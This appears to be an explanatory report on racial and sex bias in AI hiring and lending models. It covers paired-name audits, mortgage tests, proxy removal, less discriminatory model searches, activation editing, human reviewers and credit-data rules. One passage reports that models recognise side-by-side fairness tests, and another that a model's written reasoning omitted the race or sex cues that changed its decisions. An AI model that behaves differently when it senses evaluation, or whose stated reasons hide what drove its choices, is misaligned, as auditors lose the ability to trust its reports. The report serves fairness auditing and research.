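McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the split in those pairs. If neither group had an advantage, each pair would be equally likely to favour either group. With b pairs favouring one group and c the other, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which here is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Pairs built for the same advert aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole adverts, which gave a plausible range of 1.8 to 2.4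 points.

As with the z score, a large statistic doesn't mean a large gap. GPT-3.5 output a yes for about 92% of applicants with white-coded names and 90% of those with Black-coded names, an impact ratio of 0.98. A well-known 2004 experiment with human employers found a similar gap of 3.2 percentage points, but those employers called back so few applicants of either race that those with white-coded names got about 50% more callbacks.

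The gap also doesn't measure how often a model's answer changes with the name. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had a gap of only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. But its answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of them, with 871 favouring the white-coded name and 904 the Black-coded one. These changes nearly cancel out in the group averages, but an individual applicant can still lose an interview when the answer changes. Some of the changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

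### Hiring: from a white advantage to small gaps the other way

The most quoted evidence of bias against Black applicants comes from a 2024 study of three text-matching models. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) summarise it in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, and CVs rank higher the closer their numbers are to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 different names on each of 554 CVs, selected the best-matching 10% for each job description and checked which groups were overrepresented.

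The researchers ran 27 tests, covering three models in each of nine occupations. White-associated names were favored in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names were favored in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names were never favored over white men's.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't mean that the models preferred the white applicant 85% of the time. The race figures don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, so part of the preference may be for familiar names.

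Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models that do answer questions, and the table shows seven of them. A plus sign means an advantage for white-coded or men's names, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
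| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-coded names, though two of those results were weak, and four had no clear gap between Black-coded and white-coded names. Ten of the twelve models from the same period that were tested for sex bias favoured women.

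The claim that the bias reversed between model generations has weaker support, because GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) note in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that some other studies from 2024 found an advantage for women and minorities, while others found penalties for minority applicants, even with the same one-at-a-time design.

A study described by Knowledge at Wharton supports the reversal. Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed names and pronouns in job candidates' CVs and interview transcripts, then had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate them. Women and minority candidates got slightly higher ratings than white men, often by a few percentage points. The researchers also calculated impact ratios, but these were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Comparing two versions of the same application is more precise because the qualifications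 are identical.

### Why post-training may change the result

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), offers an explanation for the pattern. It compares pre-trained models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained models, which developers have also taught to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The version with full results covers 20 post-trained and 9 pre-trained models in 177 US occupations.

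Unlike an ordinary paired test, this design used CVs that stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright, and the two candidates in each choice also differed in qualifications. Each model made 70,800 choices, and a regression separated the effect of each trait from the effects of education, experience and skills.

Post-trained models choose a woman over an otherwise equal man about 53% of the time (a coefficient of 0.119, which multiplies her odds of being chosen by 1.13). This advantage is about as large as that from an extra year of education. The models choose a Black candidate over an otherwise equal white one about 52% of the time, and a disabled candidate over an otherwise equal non-disabled one about 48% of the time.

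Wang and colleagues then compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are so large because the pre-trained models barely responded to anything in the CVs. Post-training also increased the weights on qualifications, by about 240% to 350%. Relative to qualifications, sex and race therefore came to matter somewhat more and disability somewhat less.

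In the proposed mechanism, post-trained models give more credit for the same general skills when the candidate is female, Black or disabled, but post-training also adds a penalty for all three groups when a CV shows no work experience. Disabled candidates gain least overall from the extra credit and face the largest penalty. Human employers may similarly assume that someone from a disadvantaged group had to be better to get the same credentials, or assume the worst when information is missing.

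Wang and colleagues suspect that disability fares worst because the training examples cover it less. They could check this only for Olmo 3, whose training data are public. Among about 110,000 safety examples, disability came up nearly as often as race or sex, but examples that advocate equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for sex and 40% rarer than for race. Post-training also shifted the model's internal response to disability less favourably than its response to race or sex.

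The comparison of model versions is good evidence that post-training increases these effects. The explanation for the disability penalty is more tentative, because nobody retrained a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrank.

Human employers appear to discriminate much more than the models. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants got 41% fewer. The comparison is rough, because those employers decided whether to reply to an application, while the models had to choose between two candidates.

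### Tests of more recent models

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 applications per field. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a clear gap after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applications with Black-coded names were rated 0.05 points higher than those with white-coded names, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a plausible range that included zero. A larger follow-up ruled out a hiring ranking penalty for Black-coded names of more than about a twentieth of a place. The ranking results for lending and triage were less precise.

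*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports a similar result for three current models. The test included CVs of clearly different quality to check that the models could tell candidates apart. It also used weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about "culture fit" to try to provoke bias. Race and sex effects stayed very small. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the CVs were built. The one open-weight model (whose parameters anyone can download) also reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

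Larger differences can still appear in individual cases. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a Nemotron model gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. A seven-point difference could easily decide who gets an interview. But the test covered five ethnic groups and both sexes, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores will be large partly by chance.

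### Mortgage applications

The early tests on credit found much larger gaps than the hiring tests. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and gave each one three different credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In the main experiment, the prompt stated that the applicant was Black or white. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) also presented results for less direct signals of race, in slides with the same title.

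| Signal of race | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with a high or low share of Black residents | 0.3 points (could be chance) | 0.06 points |

An extra 0.35 points costs about $1,200 in the first year on the average loan of $334,000. When race was stated, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed broadly similar patterns. US lenders may not use race in their decisions, so the far smaller figures for names and cities are more realistic.

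Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also stated the applicant's race and found large gaps in open models from mid-2024. In one example, the group the model favored depended on the question. When applicants had low credit scores, a Mistral model suggested higher interest rates for Black men than for white men, but was also more confident that the Black men should get the loan.

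Two tests from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. In one, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. One application in each pair had a name associated with Black people, and the other had a name associated with white people. Three open models approved both groups at the same rate, but the models' internal activity still differed between the groups.

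In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead of the name. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They then made a copy of each that described a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. Three of four small open models refused the originals more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

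The fourth model, from Mistral, had almost no gap in refusals but tended to give more reasons for refusing the original version. The other three mostly gave more reasons for refusing that version too. In New York's Hispanic areas, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 2.46 reasons for refusing the original version and 2.27 for the other version. Extra reasons can do harm, because a refused applicant may try to fix them all before applying again.

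Agarwal and colleagues' prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, a much stronger hint than a postcode. They also used applications that lenders had refused, and Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps for riskier loans. The results are therefore a warning about small models given this kind of data, but they don't show how often a lender's own system would discriminate.

### How the test can create or hide a gap

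Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting results in three of these studies. It favoured Black-coded names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, treated Black-coded and white-coded names alike in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, and refused many more applications from minority areas in Agarwal and colleagues' test. A result may therefore not hold when the task, prompt or signal changes.

Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest social class. If a model marks down a Black-coded name, it may be responding to race, to an impression of poverty or to both. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test can't separate the two. One remedy is to use names from each racial group that suggest different class backgrounds. Stating race outright removes the ambiguity, but the mortgage results show that it can produce a much larger effect than a name.

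Results also depend on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most of them recommended lower pay for women. Asking a model to explain its answer made it 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

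A yes-or-no question sets no limit on how many applicants can pass, unlike most real screening. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91% of applicants, while an employer with hundreds of applications may want only a tenth of them. The impact ratio depends on the cut-off, so a model that easily passes the four-fifths rule on a yes-or-no question could fail it when picking the top tenth.

When a model compares candidates side by side, their order can matter as much as their names. Suppose a model picks whoever comes first in 60% of close calls. A test that always lists the white-coded name first would appear to show a racial preference even if race had no effect. Listing every pair in both orders cancels out the effect of order. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by about a tenth of a place. That was roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex, though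 the difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

Forcing a model to choose between applicants can produce misleading results. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models compare CVs in pairs. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly chose the first CV, and one comparison produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against Anglo applicants. That would normally suggest severe adverse impact, but the gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and seven of the nine called at least 94% of pairs ties. An employer whose system has to rank everyone can't allow ties, so it should also test forced choices.

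Models can also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. Hardly any answers mentioned this for single applications or for groups whose qualifications also varied. Testers who want to know how a model normally behaves should therefore avoid showing it applications that differ only in name side by side.

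### CVs without names

A CV without a name can still show signs of a person's background. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 CVs for jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. None had a name, and all listed English as the only language. The versions differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none.

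The models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues the success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

However, recognising an applicant's background hardly affected the scores. Chen and Xiao estimate that any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models recommended every applicant for the shortlist, so that part of the test could not have revealed a gap.

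A real applicant's CV often contains several clues to the same trait, while a paired test usually changes only one. If a model responds to the combination, changing only the name will understate the gap between groups.

### From a bare model to a commercial product

Nearly all these tests send a short prompt directly to a general-purpose model. A commercial product may add instructions, train the model further, combine its answer with other scores and apply a cut-off. Eightfold's software removes names before scoring a CV, so changing the name should not change the score, even if it would change the underlying model's answer. A vendor could also introduce a gap that the original model doesn't have, for example by training it on an employer's biased decisions.

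The lending studies are even further from ordinary practice. Cook and Kazinnik say that lenders don't normally let a language model decide on loans directly, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use ready-made models for mortgage underwriting. Their results are more relevant to lenders considering such a model than to most lenders, which now use credit scores.

Outside researchers can rarely test the finished products because, as Wilson and Caliskan point out, vendors seldom give them access. An employer or lender that has bought a system can test it by running pairs of applications through the same settings it uses for real applicants. The test should include exact duplicates to measure random variation in the results, and some pairs with a real difference in quality to check that the system detects it.

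The test needs enough pairs to detect a gap. If a product behaved like GPT-3.5, about 58 of 1,000 pairs would have different outcomes, split roughly 40 to 18. McNemar's statistic would be 7.6, above the 3.84 threshold. With 200 pairs, the split would be about 8 to 4 and the statistic 0.75, so the employer would probably miss the gap.

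## Correcting a score and adding a human reviewer

When a test finds a gap between groups, deleting the input that seems to cause it often narrows the gap less than people expect.

### Deleting traits and proxies

A model that isn't given race or sex may still infer them from proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper linked to Upstart, distinguishes simple proxies, where one input indicates the trait, from complex proxies, where several inputs indicate it together.

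Proxies that combine several inputs are much harder to spot. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and each of five inputs applies to 60% of women and 40% of men. An applicant with one of these inputs has a 60% chance of being a woman. If the inputs are otherwise unrelated, an applicant with all five has about an 88% chance of being a woman (odds of 1.5⁵ to 1).

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders look for proxies. Firms typically ask whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness, then measure how closely it correlates with a protected trait. Some keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a green list of those with a clear link to credit. This kind of review should catch a postcode, but it could easily pass all five inputs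 in the example because each looks harmless on its own.

Deleting the trait itself has had mixed results. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this in four areas of public policy. Deletion reduced the gaps between groups somewhat in education crowdfunding and student outcomes, had no effect in housing safety and made models for inmate mental health slightly less fair. It can make a model less fair because some inputs predict outcomes differently for different groups. If a career gap predicts less about women than about men, a model without data on sex will give women's career gaps too much weight.

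Removing sex and nationality from a model's inputs can also make it less accurate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and decide how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. Models that predicted who would do well were right about 92% of the time with those two inputs and 84.5% without them. Always giving the more common answer would have been correct 70% of the time. The sample was small and the researchers kept no separate test set, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

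*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes a subtler method, by Pope and Sydnor, which uses the trait while fitting the model so that other inputs don't stand in for it. Suppose people in group B have a default risk 4 points higher than others with the same file, and make up 80% of the people in the north of a city and 20% in the south. Living in the north has no effect of its own. A model fitted without the trait will still rate everyone in the north 2.4 points riskier than someone in the south with the same file, because the average group effect is 3.2 points in the north and 0.8 in the south. A model fitted with the trait assigns the 4 points to group B and none to the north. The lender then scores every applicant using the average group effect for the whole city, which is 2 points if the two halves have equal populations.

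This removes the penalty for living in the north, but group B may still get more refusals if, for example, its members have more missed payments on file. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group to fit the model, and it usually doesn't have that information outside mortgage lending.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender can compare whole models instead of asking which inputs are suspect. It looks for a less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Suppose the lender has two candidate models and plans to approve 860 of 2,000 applicants with either one.

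| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 74.0% | 73.8% |
| White applicants approved | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 |
| Black applicants approved | 360 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Model B ranks two fewer pairs correctly out of 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad loan, but it approves 30 more Black applicants. Because the total number of approvals is fixed, it also approves 30 fewer white applicants. The lender should also compare expected losses on the 860 loans.

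Both differences need checking on new data. With a test set of 10,000 loans, including 1,000 defaults, each AUC has a margin of error of nearly two points. Comparing the models on the same loans is more precise, but a 0.2-point difference could still be due to chance. If model B had the best impact ratio of 500 versions, some of its advantage is probably luck.

Two models can be about equally accurate and still accept different people, because many combinations of inputs predict default about equally well. Their decisions mostly match for the safest and riskiest applicants and differ near the cut-off. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that this means a less discriminatory model exists in nearly all cases where a model has a disparate impact. The argument doesn't establish how much smaller the disparity would be or how easy the model is to find.

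A search on a credit model might go like this:

1. Fit the model in the usual way and record its accuracy and its impact ratio at the planned cut-off.
2. Find the inputs that contribute most to the gap.
3. Refit the model many times, dropping or replacing those inputs and changing settings such as how many inputs it can combine.
4. Discard the versions that are too inaccurate and compare the impact ratios of the rest.
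5. Test the chosen version on data that played no part in the search.

With traditional statistical models, the only option in step 3 was to add or drop inputs, such as replacing one type of credit score with another. Machine learning allows many more changes. According to *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written by people who test credit models, these changes produce a less discriminatory model in many cases, but not all.

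The hard part is deciding how much accuracy or money to give up for a less discriminatory model. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid paying for credit reports by using its own data in a model that relies heavily on postcodes. If a model based on credit scores is less discriminatory and costs about the same, the lender has a clear reason to prefer it. The choice is harder if the reports are expensive. Upstart and its outside monitor never settled this question. Black and colleagues found that lenders' searches for less discriminatory models vary widely, and that lenders have done them mainly because of routine examinations by regulators.

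Results from Li and colleagues' exploring algorithm suggest that the trade can be worthwhile in hiring. The algorithm picked far more Black and Hispanic applicants, with a slightly lower estimated hiring rate. But a search can also appear to succeed and still leave adverse impact on real applicants, as happened for many positions at pymetrics.

### Constraints during training

A developer can also use constrained training, which minimises error + λ × gap instead of error alone. The value of λ sets how much error the developer will accept for a smaller gap.

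Suppose one version has an error of 0.300 and a gap of 0.14, and another has an error of 0.304 and a gap of 0.08. If λ is 0, training picks the first. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.314 and 0.312, so it picks the second. Trying several values of λ gives the developer a range of models to choose from, which is a more direct way to do step 3 above.

The constraint covers only the groups the developer names. A model could pass 60% each of white men and Black women but only 40% each of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the pass rate would be 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the model would satisfy separate constraints on race and sex.

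Correcting for several traits at once can be difficult. Gaudeul and colleagues first tried AI Fairness 360, a public toolkit of methods that correct data or models, but couldn't get satisfactory results for sex and nationality together. They removed both traits from the inputs instead.

### Is the correction itself discrimination?

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) states the main legal objection: anti-discrimination law forbids using protected traits in predictions, so training a model on them conflicts with the law even when the purpose is to reduce bias.

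The strength of this objection depends on the remedy. A lender that set a lower cut-off for Black applicants would clearly be treating people differently by race. Choosing model B over model A doesn't do that, because the lender scores everyone with the same formula, race isn't an input, and identical files get identical results. The lender used race only to compare totals before it made any decisions about applicants.

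A white applicant whom model A would have approved could object that the lender chose model B partly because of the race of the people it would approve. But nobody has a right to be scored by model A, and lenders choose between models for many reasons. This defence of the lender's choice is convincing when the models are about equally accurate. It is weaker if the lender gives up a lot of accuracy, and weaker still if it switches models after seeing which applicants failed.

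Constrained training and the Pope-Sydnor method are harder cases because they use data on race to help set the weights, even though the finished formula doesn't use an applicant's race.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that uses a ready-made language model usually can't retrain it, but can add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore race and sex. In earlier studies with short, simple prompts, this almost eliminated the gaps.

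In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructing a model to avoid bias still works when the prompt looks more like an employer's. They changed the names on 111 real CVs from information technology and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to detailed principles of fair hiring.

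With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

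Small changes to the task also mattered. The three commercial models showed no measurable gap when they had to write out their reasoning before answering, but a gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either one, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

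### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text:

1. Run the model on short texts that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
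3. Find b, the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. When the model reads a new CV, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

The term v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If the group averages are at 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1. CVs at 2.6 and −0.5 both move to 1, and the parts of their activations perpendicular to the direction stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex at every layer of four open models.

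The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The method also worked on CVs that suggested race only through a college, such as the historically Black Howard University or the mostly white Georgetown University, even though the directions came from separate artificial texts that stated race or suggested it through names.

Scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models, but such a test is weak evidence of whether a model can still identify the better candidate. The study also covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply the method because it has no access to the model's activations.

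Newer models may be less sensitive to context, since those tested in *Minimal But Conditional* showed only very small effects even with language about "culture fit". But that test used different prompts, so an employer's own paired tests should still include the company description and any limit on how many people can pass.

### People who follow a biased recommendation

Many employers count on a human reviewer to catch what these methods miss. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

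An online experiment then tested how people choose when the recommendations are biased. Each of the 528 participants, all in the US, picked three of five male candidates to interview for a job. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and that second group stayed the same throughout for each participant. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read the CVs. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

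The table shows how often people picked more white candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| AI recommendations | Choices with a white majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Results for low-status jobs were similar. Hiring experience made no clear difference, and the recommendations influenced even people who thought they were poor recommendations. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that bias training helps.

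People probably follow bad recommendations less than this experiment suggests. The four qualified candidates were about equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so following it didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. A recruiter might well object if the software preferred someone obviously worse. But close calls are common in hiring, and biased recommendations did the most harm in those cases in this experiment.

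### Professionals with money at stake

Gaudeul and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two of the earlier participants, and earned more if the person they picked did well at the adding task or returned more of the money. Some decided alone, some saw grades from the model without sex and nationality, and others saw grades from the model that included them, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

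These professionals followed the AI much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fairer model. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model.

The grades changed who got chosen despite the warning. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the discriminatory model, they favoured men, and Italians did worse. With the fairer model, the preference for women disappeared, but the existing bias against Italians remained.

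In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends providing such guidance, continuously monitoring outcomes and giving reviewers data on their own decisions.

### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

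The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 at the Danish job site Jobindex, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a model listed 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could check the list or skip it, then search the database and contact suitable people. The search results hid names, photos, ages and sex.

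Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of being selected by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with nobody checking it | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of vacancy rather than any benefit from seeing the list. The improvement over the AI alone is more convincing because it also appears within the vacancies where recruiters checked the list (0.71 for the top of the list and 0.85 for the people contacted).

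The ratios compare women and men across the whole database, so a shortage of vacancies in fields where many women work would lower them. Such a shortage can't fully explain the results, because men also had the advantage within 85% of job categories. The study doesn't show who was hired.

Reviewers at Jobindex could add people the model had left out, which most reviewers can't do. Suppose a filter passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a pass-rate ratio of 0.75. If a recruiter then fairly picks half of the remaining applicants in each group, the ratio is still 0.75. To select equal numbers, the recruiter would have to pick, for example, 30 of the 60 white applicants and 30 of the 45 Black applicants, which means holding white applicants to a higher standard. Review can close the gap without unequal standards only if it includes the applicants the filter rejected.

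The time and attention reviewers give each candidate probably matter too. At Jobindex, the ratio rose from 0.73 for the profiles recruiters saw to 0.78 for those they opened and 0.85 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that closer scrutiny made the selection fairer, although the data can't prove it. They also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a good one, apparently because they paid less attention when using the good one.

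### Overrides in lending

Loan officers can use their discretion to correct a score or to add their own bias. Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage results suggest that this discretion did little harm on average. But less discretion may sometimes help, judging by the allegations about overrides at Earnest and the rise in lending to Black-owned firms when banks automated pandemic loans.

A lender can compare how often its loan officers override the model for different groups. Suppose the model refuses 200 white and 200 Black applicants, and officers then approve 20 of the white applicants and 8 of the Black ones. The difference has a z score of 2.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the lender should compare the files to see whether the officers had good reasons. It can also hide the model's score from officers for a random sample of applications. If they make the same decisions without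 the score, they are at least reaching their own conclusions, but if approvals in one group change sharply, the score is influencing their decisions.

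## Rules on permitted data, notice, reasons and review

How much a refused applicant can find out depends on where they live and whether they applied for a loan or a job. EU law limits the data a lender may use and gives people rights against many kinds of automated decisions. US federal law gives loan applicants a right to be told the reasons for a refusal, but most job applicants have no such right. Colorado and California will partly fill that gap in January 2027.

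### What EU lenders may look at

The strictest limits come from the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 18* (2023) requires lenders to assess applicants on their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Lenders can't use sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or religion, and social networks don't count as a permitted source. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 19* (2023) also bars lenders from using social network data found in a credit database.

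Neither article mentions device types or email providers, but an order placed at 3 a.m. hardly seems to count as information about someone's finances. Payment records are much more likely to count. Because the limits apply to assessments of creditworthiness, a lender may still be able to use device data to detect fraud. The directive probably wouldn't cover the German furniture retailer's invoices, since it exempts shops that give customers up to 14 days to pay without interest or an outside lender.

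The directive also makes it harder to find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. Monedo's loans to randomly chosen applicants would be hard to defend under this rule. A lender might still be able to run a trial with applicants just below its cut-off, because someone with a 20% risk of default will probably repay.

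When a lender refuses an application, it has to tell the applicant without delay and say whether the assessment was automated. If it was, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. If the refusal followed a database check, the lender must also say which database it used, what the check found and which categories of data it considered. Lenders can't rely on credit history alone. This should help people with little credit history, though lenders are not obliged to lend to them.

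### Most countries were late

EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to pass the national laws that the directive needs to take effect, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023) explains. Most missed the deadline. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reports that the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states, all except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia, for failing to notify it of complete national laws. Denmark's law was due to start on time, on 20 November 2026, according to Monthio's *CCD2 implementation*.

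The Commission's list isn't a reliable guide to where the rules apply today. It includes France, which Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* classes as having fully adopted the directive in September 2025, and other countries may have adopted it since. Where a country hasn't yet put the directive into national law, a borrower generally can't enforce it against a private lender. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in every member state without needing a national law, so the rights it gives against automated decisions don't depend on whether a country has adopted the directive.

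### Phone data in India

India's central bank bars lending apps from accessing the files, media, contact list, call logs and telephone functions on a borrower's phone. It introduced the ban in its 2022 guidelines and kept it in the directions that replaced them in 2025. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, with explicit consent, to sign up a customer or check their identity. For anything else, the lender needs a reason and the borrower's consent, which the borrower can later withdraw.

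The ban blocks access to call logs, which had been the Indian lender CASHe's most useful phone data for predicting default. But some lenders' collectors had used contact lists to shame borrowers in front of their families and colleagues. Asking for consent wouldn't have solved this, because people who urgently need money tend to agree to whatever the app requests. Google adopted a similar rule for its app store in 2023, barring personal loan apps from reading contacts and photos.

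### Reports on applicants in the US

The US has no comparable list of permitted data, but its Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that collect information about people and supply it to others in "consumer reports". These are reports that cover matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation and help someone decide on credit, insurance or a job. Credit bureau files are the main example, and companies that sell background checks generally accept that the Act covers them too.

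An employer that wants such a report has to take these steps:

1. Tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission.
2. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, send them a copy and a summary of their rights.
3. After the rejection, name the company that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

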